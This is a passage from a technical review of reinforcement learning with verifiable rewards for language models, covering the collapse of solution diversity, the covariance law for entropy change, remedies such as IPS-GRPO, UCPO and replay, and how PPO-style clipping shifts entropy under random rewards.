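A KL penalty is another exception, because the optimal policy under it keeps equally rewarded outputs in the same ratio as in the reference model. If the reference model is the starting policy in the three-output example, any positive β eventually returns the ratio of the two correct outputs to 3 to 1, even with the ordinary gradient. Drift can still move the ratio away from 3 to 1 during training, and with a very small β the return may take longer than any practical training run.

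The result also depends on what counts as one output. Suppose the first solution is algebraic and its probability of 0.6 is spread over 60 wordings, each with its own logit and a probability of 0.01. The second is geometric and has a single wording with a probability of 0.2. Each algebraic logit then rises at a rate of 0.002 and the geometric logit at 0.04, so the geometric solution gains on the algebraic one even though the algebraic one is three times as common. Lochab and colleagues treat each solution method as if it had one logit, which makes sense only if reinforcing one algebraic wording also raises the logits of the others.

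Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give some evidence that a solution method can behave somewhat like a single output, though less neatly than in the three-output example. They took pairs of correct solutions to MATH-500 problems from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how much their gradients overlapped, meaning how much reinforcing one solution would raise the probability of the other. Another language model labelled the solution methods. Pairs with the same method overlapped far more than pairs with different methods, which often had little or even negative overlap.

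### A small experiment with every probability visible

Lochab and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy consisting of 20 logits, one for each possible output, and tracked all the probabilities for 300 steps. Three outputs were correct. When their initial probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1, the one that started as the most likely finished with the highest probability in all five runs. The final entropy among the correct outputs was about 16% of its maximum, equivalent to 1.2 equally likely answers. With a milder initial imbalance of 1.5:1.2:1, the output that started as the most likely again finished highest in every run, and the final entropy was equivalent to 1.4 equally likely answers.

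In the runs where the correct outputs started with equal probabilities, the drift was zero at first because none of them was ahead. All five runs still collapsed, three to the first output and one to each of the others. Chance must have broken the tie, and the drift then increased the lead.

Lochab and colleagues also prove that the odds diverge and conclude that the divergence accelerates, but their proof holds the advantage of correct outputs fixed. In GRPO, this advantage falls as accuracy rises, so the drift in the earlier table slows even as the gap in probabilities widens.

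A rare output is also at a disadvantage because training often fails to sample it. With eight rollouts per prompt, an output with probability 1% appears in a group only 7.7% of the time. Yu, Chen and colleagues prove that, with one logit per output and advantages that sum to zero, the logit of an output missing from the group does not change.

A correct output that isn't sampled can still gain probability, because its probability also depends on the other outputs' logits. Lochab and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that its probability can only fall and that the loss is irreversible. Suppose a wrong output has a probability of 60%, a common correct one 39% and a rare correct one 1%, and the sampled group contains one wrong output and one common correct one. A small update lowers the wrong output's logit and raises the common correct one's by the same amount. Because the wrong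 output was the more probable of the two, the rare output's probability rises slightly. The rare output still falls further behind the common correct one, and it will usually lose probability too once correct answers are in the majority.

### Counting solutions in trained language models

Measuring mode collapse in a language model requires a way to tell when two correct answers are really different. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built ModeBench, a benchmark with an automatic checker that determines whether each answer is correct and which solution it represents. The tasks involve colouring graphs, combining numbers to reach a target, writing Python code, solving algebra problems and choosing ingredients under constraints.

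The main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem represent different solutions. This probability is 0.375 if a model splits its correct answers 75% to 25% between two solutions, and 0.058 if the split is 97% to 3%. Unlike a count of distinct correct answers, the measure doesn't rise merely because the model is right more often.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each kind of task with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, an algorithm that combines objectives for different numbers of samples. They repeated each training run with five random seeds. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons with the model before training. On the Python tasks, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with Dr. GRPO this number fell to as few as 22.

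The drift would cause such a fall, but so could other things. For example, the network may have learned to use one reliable method across many problems, as seemed to happen with solution formats in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

The results for commercial models are harder to interpret. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-colouring problems and sampled eight answers to each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the model averaged only 1.16 distinct colourings per problem. Even with 512 answers per problem in a separate test, it found only one to four solutions to each of the Python problems, which have several hundred solutions on average.

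The researchers only sampled from seven hosted models and had no earlier versions to compare them with, so the results can't show how much of the concentration came from reinforcement learning. A model that always tries colours in the order the problem lists them would repeat itself however it had learned that habit. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, since a small model that makes many mistakes can vary its correct answers more just because its methods are less consistent.

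### Can the loss of strategies reduce accuracy?

Huang and colleagues argue that losing variety among correct answers eventually lowers accuracy. In their experiments with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and two penalised versions of GRPO, accuracy first improved and later fell abruptly.

Huang and colleagues explain this with two theorems. They define a strategy as a group of outputs that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. The first theorem assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, and that the learning rate, clipping limit and output length satisfy certain inequalities. Under these conditions, gradient descent will very probably concentrate nearly all of a prompt's probability on one strategy. The second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies needed for any given accuracy across a varied set of problems. Huang and colleagues infer that concentration must eventually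 push the number of usable strategies below this minimum, and that accuracy then collapses.

Concentration doesn't have to be harmful on a single prompt. In the three-output example, accuracy rises along with the favoured answer's share. Harm would have to come from strategies shared between prompts, for instance if a model applied one method to problems that need another. The researchers' second theorem doesn't cover GPQA, a science test with four options per question, because answers to different questions overlap too much, so concentration there need not cause a collapse.

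A sudden drop in accuracy can have causes other than lost strategies. Zheng and colleagues produced one by letting the rollout and training programs assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Huang and colleagues report that a warning signal based on how similar the gradients in a group are rose before accuracy fell. That order supports their explanation, but similar gradients could be an early sign of several kinds of failure.

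A fixed KL penalty can't always prevent concentration, but the proof of this covers only cases where one strategy earns a clearly higher reward than the next best.

### Remedies as tests of the explanation

If common answers take over because training samples them more often, then cancelling the effect of frequency should preserve the alternatives. Sinha and colleagues do this by dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group, a method they call IPS-GRPO, for inverse probability scaling.

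Suppose a group of ten rollouts contains six copies of one correct answer, two of another and two wrong answers. The scaled rewards are 1/0.6, or 1.67, for the common correct answer, 1/0.2, or 5, for the rarer one and 0 for the wrong answers. Their average over the ten rollouts is 2, so the advantages are −0.33, +3 and −2, and the common correct answer becomes less likely. Training stops favouring the rarer correct answer when the two are equally frequent.

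On HypoSpace, a benchmark in which many hypotheses fit the same data, IPS-GRPO raised the share of valid hypotheses covered by the trained model's samples from 16% to 44% on causal inference, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 61% on a genetics task. These large gains, averaged over five runs, are good evidence that how often an output is sampled affects whether it takes over.

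The method is sensitive to its settings. On the causal task, coverage ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the lower limit placed on the estimated frequencies. There was no simple trend, and a group of 32 did worse than a group of 16 at two of the three limits tested.

A greater obstacle in ordinary text is identifying which rollouts represent the same outcome. Comparing complete texts would make nearly every rollout in a group unique. When all are unique, their frequencies are equal, and GRPO's usual normalisation cancels the scaling. Sinha and colleagues add that their method doesn't directly apply to algorithms with a learned baseline, such as PPO.

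IPS-GRPO also makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, which is a questionable goal when rewards differ. If one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre answers have rewards of 0.1 each, the excellent answer gets only 9% of the probability.

Lochab and colleagues instead add a penalty when the distribution over correct outputs is not uniform. Their method, UCPO, shifts some of the total advantage from common correct rollouts to uncommon ones. With one logit per output, the exact gradient of their objective pushes correct outputs further apart in probability when J is below 1 minus the penalty weight and closer together when J is above it. At a weight of 0.2, which they used for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the turning point is J = 0.8, where the three-output example starts.

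| Update in the three-output example | Initial change in log-odds | Final shares of the correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | +0.08 | Slowly approaching 100% and 0% |
| Natural gradient | 0 | 75% and 25% |
| Ordinary gradient with a KL penalty | +0.08 | 75% and 25% |
| UCPO, weight 0.2 | 0 | 50% and 50% |
| IPS | −0.80 | 50% and 50% |

Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with GRPO on three models and five mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher with UCPO. Single-attempt accuracy was 2 points lower for the smallest model and nearly the same for the other two. The share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that appeared in none of the model's other correct solutions was 21.5% with UCPO, compared with 18.2% with GRPO.

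These gains are consistent with the explanation but don't rule out others. On one of the 7-billion-parameter models, a method that adds an entropy bonus to the advantage reached an average pass@64 of 83.1%, compared with 83.3% for UCPO. Yu, Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by dividing the advantages of correct rollouts by ten. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this kept pass@256 level with the base model, whereas GRPO fell below it on two of three benchmarks. The change weakens the feedback among correct answers, but it also gives much more weight to suppressing wrong ones. It sometimes made training unstable.

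Lochab and colleagues prove that a uniform distribution over correct answers is the safest choice if some of them might stop working and nobody knows which. This makes it an attractive target for a short list of graph colourings. In free text, however, the correct outputs include countless rambling or needlessly complicated solutions, and a model that produced each of them as often as a clear one would be unpleasant to use. The natural gradient and the KL penalty avoid this by keeping the original proportions, but they also keep a good solution rare if it started out rare.

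Mesh Learning, by Huang and colleagues, has another language model suggest four solution methods for each training problem. It trains on rollouts for each suggestion and penalises any method that grows faster than the others. On the AIME 2026 competition, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% with the best standard algorithm. Suggesting methods without the balancing penalty brought little or no improvement, so exposure to more methods doesn't explain the gain. Mesh Learning requires the suggestions to be generated in advance.

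d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the effect of frequency most directly. Their program stores the first example of each correct solution the model finds and regularly trains the model on the stored examples. Each solution gets the same weight, so one found once counts as much in training as one found a thousand times. They compared this with a version that stored the same kind of examples but weighted each solution by how often the model had found it. Equal weights preserved more variety. On graph colouring, the model trained with equal weights found about 0.6 more solutions per problem, and its pass@8 was 6.6 points higher. Across all tasks, the two versions were about equally accurate.

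That comparison is more informative about the drift than the larger gains over training without replay. On the smallest model, replay combined with MaxRL raised pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. But replay adds training updates on answers already known to be correct, which could improve accuracy even without drift.

Replay also made the models more adaptable. The researchers had a model give eight answers to a problem, then removed an ingredient or a colour from the problem. Models trained with replay were more likely to have at least one answer that was still valid.

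Replay can only preserve solutions that the model has found at least once, and it needs a checker that can tell solutions apart. A KL penalty preserved variety better than replay did in the Python and ingredient tasks, where the untrained model already produced varied answers.

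## When entropy falls during training, and when it rises

Most training programs can't distinguish between different correct solutions, so developers usually track entropy instead. In published runs, entropy tends to fall early and steeply, and many researchers read this as a sign that the model has stopped exploring. But the expected reward J has no entropy term, and training sometimes raises entropy. The direction of the change depends mainly on whether the outputs with above-average rewards were already likely.

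### Token entropy and whole-output entropy

Whole-output entropy, the entropy over complete outputs, is the sum of the next-token entropies along an output, averaged over outputs sampled from the model. Training programs log the average token entropy, which also divides by output length.

Both numbers can stay high while a model's final answers become identical. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question in 21 tokens. At 20 positions it is equally likely to choose either of two synonyms, and at one position it is equally likely to choose 12 or 15 as the answer. Training then makes it always choose 12.

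| | Average token entropy | Whole-output entropy | Entropy of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 14.6 | 0.69 |
| After training | 0.66 | 13.9 | 0 |

The final answer has lost all its variety, but the other two measures have fallen by only 5%.

If rewards are 1 or 0, whole-output entropy splits exactly into three parts, as Yu and colleagues show:

H = H(right or wrong) + J × H(correct outputs) + (1 − J) × H(wrong outputs).

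H can therefore fall because the model makes fewer errors, or because its errors or its correct answers become less varied.

### The covariance law

Suppose a small update changes each probability p(s) by dp(s). The probabilities still sum to 1, so the changes sum to zero, and the change in entropy simplifies to

dH = −Σ dp(s) log p(s).

Under the natural gradient with step size η, log p(s) changes by ηA(s), so p(s) changes by η p(s) A(s). Substituting this gives

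dH = −η Σ p(s) A(s) log p(s) = −η Cov(log p, A).

The sum equals a covariance because the average advantage is zero. When more likely outputs tend to have higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

Under the ordinary gradient with one logit per output, each logit changes by η p(s) A(s), and the law becomes

dH = −η Cov(log p, p × A).

The extra factor p gives more weight to outputs that are already more probable. Both versions also apply to the choice of a single next token, with token probabilities and advantages replacing those of complete outputs. They are first-order approximations, so they are accurate only for small steps.

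Under the natural gradient, entropy falls in one example and rises in another. In both, the model has two correct outputs with reward 1 and one wrong output with reward 0.

| Correct outputs | Wrong output | Initial rate of change | Entropy at start | Highest entropy | Entropy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.13 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.9 | +0.26 | 0.39 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

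The model that starts at 80% accuracy is the three-output example from the previous section. Its most likely output is correct, so the covariance is positive and entropy falls until only the correct outputs remain, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25.

The model that starts at 10% accuracy puts most of its probability on one wrong output. Training spreads the distribution out by moving probability to the two rare correct outputs. Entropy peaks at 1.10, when accuracy reaches two thirds and all three outputs are equally likely, then falls to 0.69 as the remaining errors disappear. Logs started at the peak would show only a decline, even though entropy ends higher than it began.

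The ordinary gradient gives the same initial directions. In the 80% example, however, entropy falls below 0.56 because the policy keeps drifting towards the more common correct answer. Entropy is about 0.15 when accuracy reaches 99.9%.

Real training usually resembles the 80% example. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that if a base model's likelier answers already tend to be better, the covariance is positive and entropy falls even when training is strictly on-policy. The opposite case, in which the model is confidently wrong, contributes few updates because rollouts seldom include a correct answer.

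### Does the law hold in real training?

Much of the debate about entropy in RLVR goes back to *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They derived the covariance law for language models and reported that the covariance and the measured entropy differences "matched exactly". The covariance also stayed mostly positive throughout training, which would explain a steady fall in entropy.

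Later tests of the law have given conflicting results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five ways and compared the entropy change at each step with both versions of the covariance. The correlations were generally weak. Yu and colleagues instead compared saved checkpoints from 11 training runs. The law predicted the direction of change correctly in 42 of 44 cases, and its predictions of the size of the change had an R² of 0.94 and a median error of 12.7%.

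The two studies tested different claims. For a small update, the entropy of a next-token distribution changes by −Cov(log p, Δz), where Δz is the change in each token's logit. This follows from calculus, whatever caused the logits to change. The covariance law also assumes that training changes each token's logit in proportion to the token's advantage, or to its probability times its advantage. Yu and colleagues measured Δz directly, over the full vocabulary, by subtracting one checkpoint's logits from the next. They confirmed that the first-order formula remains accurate over fairly long stretches of training, but they didn't test whether advantages determine the logit changes. The 2025 study used advantages, so its test could also fail if the assumption about training is wrong.

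The 2025 study attributes the mismatch to the optimiser. Its derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but its experiments used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by repeating the runs with plain gradient steps. Shared parameters are another possible cause. In the general law that Petrenko and colleagues derive, the change in entropy also depends on how much the gradients of different tokens overlap, and the law reduces to the simpler covariance form only if they don't overlap.

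*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate of the covariance treats entropy as uniform across the prompts in a batch. Pooling tokens from different contexts can then produce a covariance that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose half the tokens come from correct answers, and each has probability 1 and an advantage of +1. The other half come from wrong answers, where the model chooses evenly between two tokens, and each has an advantage of −1. Within each context, all possible tokens are equally likely, so the law predicts no change in entropy. The pooled covariance, however, is 0.35, which wrongly predicts a fall.

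Hao and colleagues' own formula calculates the change in entropy separately for each context and includes the effect of clipping. They compared both estimates with the true change during GRPO training of three models.

| Test | Source of the logit change | Compared between | Rank correlation with the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting Entropy* | Advantages | Training steps | Generally small |
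| Hao and colleagues, earlier estimate | Advantages, pooled | Training steps | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Hao and colleagues, their formula | Advantages, per context | Training steps | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Yu and colleagues | Measured logits | Saved checkpoints | 0.99 |

The large improvement in Hao and colleagues' comparison suggests that pooling accounts for much of the failure. The optimiser and shared parameters could explain the remaining gap, though Yu and colleagues also compared checkpoints much further apart, where random fluctuations matter less. Measuring the logit changes at every step of a run like those in the 2025 study would help separate these explanations. For now, the law is a good guide to why entropy changes, but it can't reliably forecast the next step from advantages.

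### Which updates lower entropy

If an update raises the logit of one token by a small amount δ, entropy changes by −δ p(log p + H), where p is the token's probability. Entropy falls when p is above e^(−H), which is one divided by the effective number of options. In the earlier example with three drinks, that threshold is 0.36. Making "tea" more likely lowers entropy because its probability is 0.5, while making "coffee" more likely raises entropy because its probability is 0.3. Lowering a logit has the opposite effect, so there are four cases.

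| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a rewarded answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a penalised answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Likely tokens appear in rollouts more often, so the left-hand column has more influence. Rewarding answers should therefore lower entropy overall, and penalising them should raise it. The 2025 study tested this with two restricted training runs, both starting at an entropy of 0.37 nats per token. Entropy fell to 0.015 when training used only tokens with non-negative advantages, and rose to 0.88 when it used only tokens with non-positive advantages. Ordinary GRPO, which uses both, ended at 0.018. Hao and colleagues saw the same pattern.

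Positive advantages are thus the main cause of the fall in entropy, but penalising an unlikely token also sharpens the distribution. In wrong answers, a few tokens can have a large effect. Yu and colleagues looked at sampled tokens with positive covariance, the kind that lowers entropy. In trained models, the top 1% accounted for 70% to 99% of the total in wrong answers, but only 5% to 18% in correct ones. (For one algorithm, the "top 1%" in wrong answers included more than half of all tokens because many values were tied.) The untrained models already had a similar imbalance, so reinforcement learning didn't create it.

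*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimated each token's contribution to the change in entropy and found that decreases outweighed increases most strongly in the first 50 steps. Average entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero with either eight updates per batch or only one, so collapse does not require repeated updates on old rollouts.

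Off-policy updates can still make the loss of entropy worse. In the 2025 study, the final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch and 0.018 with four. Petrenko and colleagues likewise found that models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, considerably more than with RLOO, a strictly on-policy algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others. Xu and colleagues may have seen a smaller difference partly because their strictly on-policy experiments used a learning rate nearly three times as high.

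Entropy falls partly because the model makes fewer mistakes. In all 12 models that Yu and colleagues compared, wrong answers had higher average token entropy than correct ones, and the difference persisted when they compared answers to the same questions. If token entropy averages 0.4 in wrong answers and 0.2 in correct ones, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.32 to 0.24, without either kind of answer becoming less varied.

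### Entropy that rises, and entropy that cycles

Entropy behaves differently when models learn to act as agents. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained Qwen and Llama models on household tasks in a text-based simulation and on shopping tasks in a simulated web shop. Entropy fell at first, then rose sharply, subsided and rose again, often several times in one run.

Li and colleagues divide the process into three phases. Early training mostly teaches the model to write valid commands, so probability moves away from a wide range of malformed outputs and entropy falls. Once most commands are valid, correct and wrong attempts have similar internal representations. Their gradients overlap, so penalising a wrong attempt also makes similar correct ones less likely. Probability shifts from likely outputs to less likely ones, and entropy rises. As the attempts become more varied,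 their gradients overlap less, and training can again reinforce the correct ones. This makes the attempts similar again, and the cycle restarts.

The covariance law still applies to these cycles if it uses the actual changes in probability. Li and colleagues prove that whole-output entropy rises whenever log p(s) covaries negatively with its own rate of change. Advantages alone would be misleading, because a correct attempt can have a positive advantage and still lose probability because it resembles a penalised one. Their measurements fit this account, since the average log-probability of correct attempts fell during training, and wrong attempts overlapped more strongly with the rest of the group just before entropy rose than afterwards.

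When entropy rose, the models repeated sentences more often and chose product features that didn't appear on the page, so the added entropy did not bring more useful variety. An attempt with repeated sentences can still complete its task and earn the full reward, so training sometimes reinforced the repetition, and it persisted after entropy fell. In one run with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward dropped to zero after entropy rose.

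To reduce the overlap, Li and colleagues added a small classifier that learns to tell correct from wrong attempts using the model's internal representations. Its training signal pushes the representations of correct and wrong attempts apart. This method, called SEAL, dampened the cycles and raised the success rate in the web shop from 77% to 80% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO. For the Llama model that had collapsed, success rose from 0% to 80%. These results support the proposed mechanism, though learning to recognise correct attempts might improve performance even without affecting entropy.

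Numerical precision can also affect whether entropy falls or rises. Petrenko and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DAPO on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Entropy collapsed with the usual 16-bit number format, bfloat16. It rose when they switched to float16, which stores more digits, and stopped rounding the log-probabilities used for clipping. They suggest that some reported collapses were artefacts of rounding.

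### Does a model pay for accuracy with entropy?

Cui and colleagues argue that performance is "traded from" entropy. They fitted the relation

R = −a e^H + b,

where R is performance on a test, H is average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the training run. Since e^H is the effective number of options per token, the formula makes performance rise by a fixed amount for each option removed. At H = 0 nothing is left to remove, so R can't exceed b − a.

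The fit in *The Entropy Mechanism* is based on runs of eleven open models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models achieved 76% of their eventual gain.

These figures fit the formula well, but they would also fit a straight line. If entropy starts at 0.3, the formula predicts that losing 73% of it brings 76% of the possible gain, while a straight line predicts 73%. More importantly, a close fit doesn't show that lower entropy causes better performance. Training makes a model more accurate and more certain at the same time, so performance would rise as entropy fell even if entropy had no effect on it.

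Changing entropy directly is a better test of whether a model has to lose entropy to learn. The 2025 study used an adaptive entropy bonus, which rewards the model for entropy whenever entropy drops below a target. With the target set at the starting value, entropy fell briefly, recovered and then fluctuated around the target, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. Accuracy ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO. Performance can therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy. This doesn't contradict the fitted curve, which describes only runs without such intervention.

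The relation between entropy and accuracy also varies between tests. As the Qwen model trained on mathematics, its entropy had a rank correlation of −0.89 with average accuracy on a coding test and +0.63 on an instruction-following test. For a Llama model, the correlation on the same instruction-following test was −0.83. Because its sign can differ between models, the relation is a poor basis for predicting a performance ceiling.

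### What entropy-preserving methods gained

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that target the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov ignores the updates on some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. Both differ from the clipping in PPO, which depends on how far a probability has moved. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, gives a Clip-Cov fraction of 0.0002, or one token in 5,000, though different kinds of run used different settings.

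verl's *Recipe* (2025), documentation for an open-source training program, gives Cui and colleagues' results on seven mathematics tests. KL-Cov raised the average score from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Clip-Cov reached 40.4 and 50.3. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as with GRPO once GRPO's had levelled off.

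The 2025 study tested the same methods on a different 7-billion-parameter model. It also tested a method that gives uncertain tokens a larger advantage, and its own method, which adjusts the weight of positive advantages to keep entropy near a target. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training method | Final token entropy | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
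| Larger advantages for uncertain tokens | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| Random positive updates removed | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Positive advantages reweighted | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Non-positive advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Accuracy on a single attempt hardly depends on entropy here. The method with the lowest entropy in the table is among the most accurate, and randomly dropping as many positive updates as Clip-Cov does gives the same accuracy. Every method that kept more entropy than GRPO has a higher pass@64 than GRPO, by about 2 to 4.5 points. The table has no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

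The benefit for repeated attempts didn't extend to other subjects. On coding and instruction-following tests, pass@64 averaged 52.5% with GRPO, 51.8% with Clip-Cov and 44.3% with only non-positive advantages, compared with 55.3% for the untrained model.

Giving uncertain tokens a larger advantage was meant to encourage exploration, but it left entropy slightly lower than GRPO did. Hao and colleagues explain that this can happen because uncertain tokens undergo the largest entropy changes in either direction, so increasing their advantages speeds up a fall that has already begun. Their method, STEER, instead reduces the weight of tokens with a large predicted entropy change.

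Other methods balance the opposing updates. Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, estimates how much each token raises or lowers entropy, then rescales the two groups so that their effects cancel. If the increases in a batch total 1 unit and the decreases total 3, it multiplies the increases by 1.5 and the decreases by 0.5. Petrenko and colleagues' REPO subtracts β(log p + H) from each token's advantage, where β is the strength of this correction, not of a KL penalty. This favours rare tokens over common ones. REPO adjusts β during training to keep entropy near its starting value.

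In the 80% example, this correction with β = 0.455 makes the initial change in entropy zero under the natural gradient. The advantages change from +0.2, +0.2 and −0.8 to 0, +0.5 and −0.5, so training raises the probability of the rarer correct answer and initially leaves that of the common one unchanged. Accuracy still improves, but its initial rate of improvement drops from 0.16 to 0.10.

Holding entropy constant throughout training would be a mistake in this example. A model that gives only the two correct outputs has an entropy of at most 0.69, so a model that must stay at 0.95 has to keep making errors, and its accuracy can't exceed about 90%. The limit is less severe for free text, which can be correct in many more ways. But an untrained model's entropy comes partly from the variety of its mistakes, which there is no reason to preserve.

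### When low entropy does harm

Low entropy seems to harm later learning more than current accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on AIME-style mathematics and then on AppWorld, or in the reverse order, with three random seeds for each comparison. Models first trained with GRPO did significantly worse in the second stage than models first trained with DAPO or REPO, which had kept more entropy. This is consistent with how reinforcement learning works, since a model can only reinforce solutions that it still produces. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so a stronger test would be to raise a GRPO-trained model's entropy without teaching it anything new, then repeat the second stage.

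Petrenko and colleagues also found that a model's entropy over the whole of training predicted test accuracy better than its final entropy did. The link was stronger on AppWorld than on AIME, which they suggest is because the Qwen3 models had already trained heavily on problems like those in AIME, leaving less to discover. However, their best AppWorld result, 79% on the standard test set, came from RLOO without explicit entropy control.

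Falling entropy can also make a model's confidence less informative. In the 2025 study, GRPO raised the average token probability of both correct and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between the two averages. An entropy penalty made this worse, and an entropy bonus reduced it. Accuracy scores don't capture this loss, but it matters to anyone who uses a model's probabilities to decide which answers to trust.

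## Clipping, and what happens when the reward is random

Training can make a model's outputs less varied because of the rewards or because of the algorithm, and in ordinary training runs both causes can act at once. Random rewards help tell them apart. If a coin toss decides each rollout's reward, no output earns more than another on average, so any steady change in the model has to come from the algorithm.

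The ideal update is zero in this case. Every output has an average reward of 0.5, so

J = Σ p(s) × 0.5 = 0.5,

whatever the probabilities are. Since J is the same for every policy, its gradient is zero. A single batch still moves the model, because some outputs win more coin tosses than others, but these moves have no preferred direction.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, gives a more general rule. Random errors multiply the learning signal by a factor of 1 minus the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, minus the share of right answers that it rejects. If a coin toss decides the reward, the factor is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In a code-generation experiment in the review, a checker with a factor of zero produced no learning, as the rule predicts.

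### How clipping works

PPO and GRPO usually make several updates per batch of rollouts and weight each token by the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. Each token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A)

to the objective, where clip(…) replaces ρ with the nearest limit if it lies outside the range. If the advantage A is positive, the contribution stops growing once ρ passes the upper limit, so the token's gradient becomes zero. If A is negative, the gradient becomes zero once ρ falls below the lower limit. With the common setting of 0.2 for both, the limits are 1.2 and 0.8.

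| Probability at sampling | Upper limit 1.2 | Upper limit 1.28 | Lower limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | never reached | never reached | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.008 |

With an upper clipping limit of 1.2 times the old probability, a token that starts at 50% can gain 10 percentage points before clipping cancels the effect of further rewards, while a token that starts at 1% can gain only 0.2 points. A token that starts above about 83% (1/1.2) can't reach the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 100%.

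One large step can overshoot these limits, and updates to other tokens can keep moving a clipped token's probability. The limits also reset with each batch, so a token that rises by the full 20% every time goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches.

### Why the two limits affect entropy in opposite directions

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and all the others a total of 0.05. The rewards are random, and the first update happens to lower the top token to 0.93. The others now total 0.07, so the ratio of their new probability to their old one is 1.4, which is above the upper clipping limit. In the next update, clipping removes the effect of positive advantages for these tokens but not of negative ones. On average they lose probability, and entropy falls.

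If the first update instead raises the top token to 0.97, the other tokens fall to a combined 0.03 and their ratio is 0.6. Clipping then removes the gradient from their negative advantages but not from their positive ones, so on average they gain probability and entropy rises. The top token's ratio stays between 0.98 and 1.02, so clipping doesn't affect it. The upper limit therefore works against increases in entropy and the lower limit against decreases.

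*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It divides the change in entropy into the part that would occur without clipping, given by the covariance law, and a part due to each clipping limit. With random rewards, the first part vanishes to first order, leaving only the effects of clipping.

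Their proof assumes that each token in each context has its own logit and that one token has nearly all the probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that token needs a probability of at least about 98.7%. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model they examined, the top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, but the model is almost certain at these positions, so they contribute little entropy. Their claim depends on experiments for the positions where the model is uncertain.

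In the most direct of these experiments, Park and colleagues trained a model for one update with true rewards, copied it along with the optimiser's internal state, and varied only the clipping in the second update. Turning on the upper limit lowered average token entropy by about 0.0015, and turning on the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. The experiment used AdamW and an ordinary network, so the directions of both effects hold outside the simplified theory.

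Over full runs with random rewards and both clipping limits set at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. One likely reason is that a 20% rise is a smaller proportional change than a 20% fall (undoing the fall takes a 25% rise), so random drift reaches the upper limit sooner. When training started from a network with random weights, whose next-token distribution is close to uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant. Clipping lowers entropy in pretrained language models because they are already confident at most positions.

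### Loosening the upper limit

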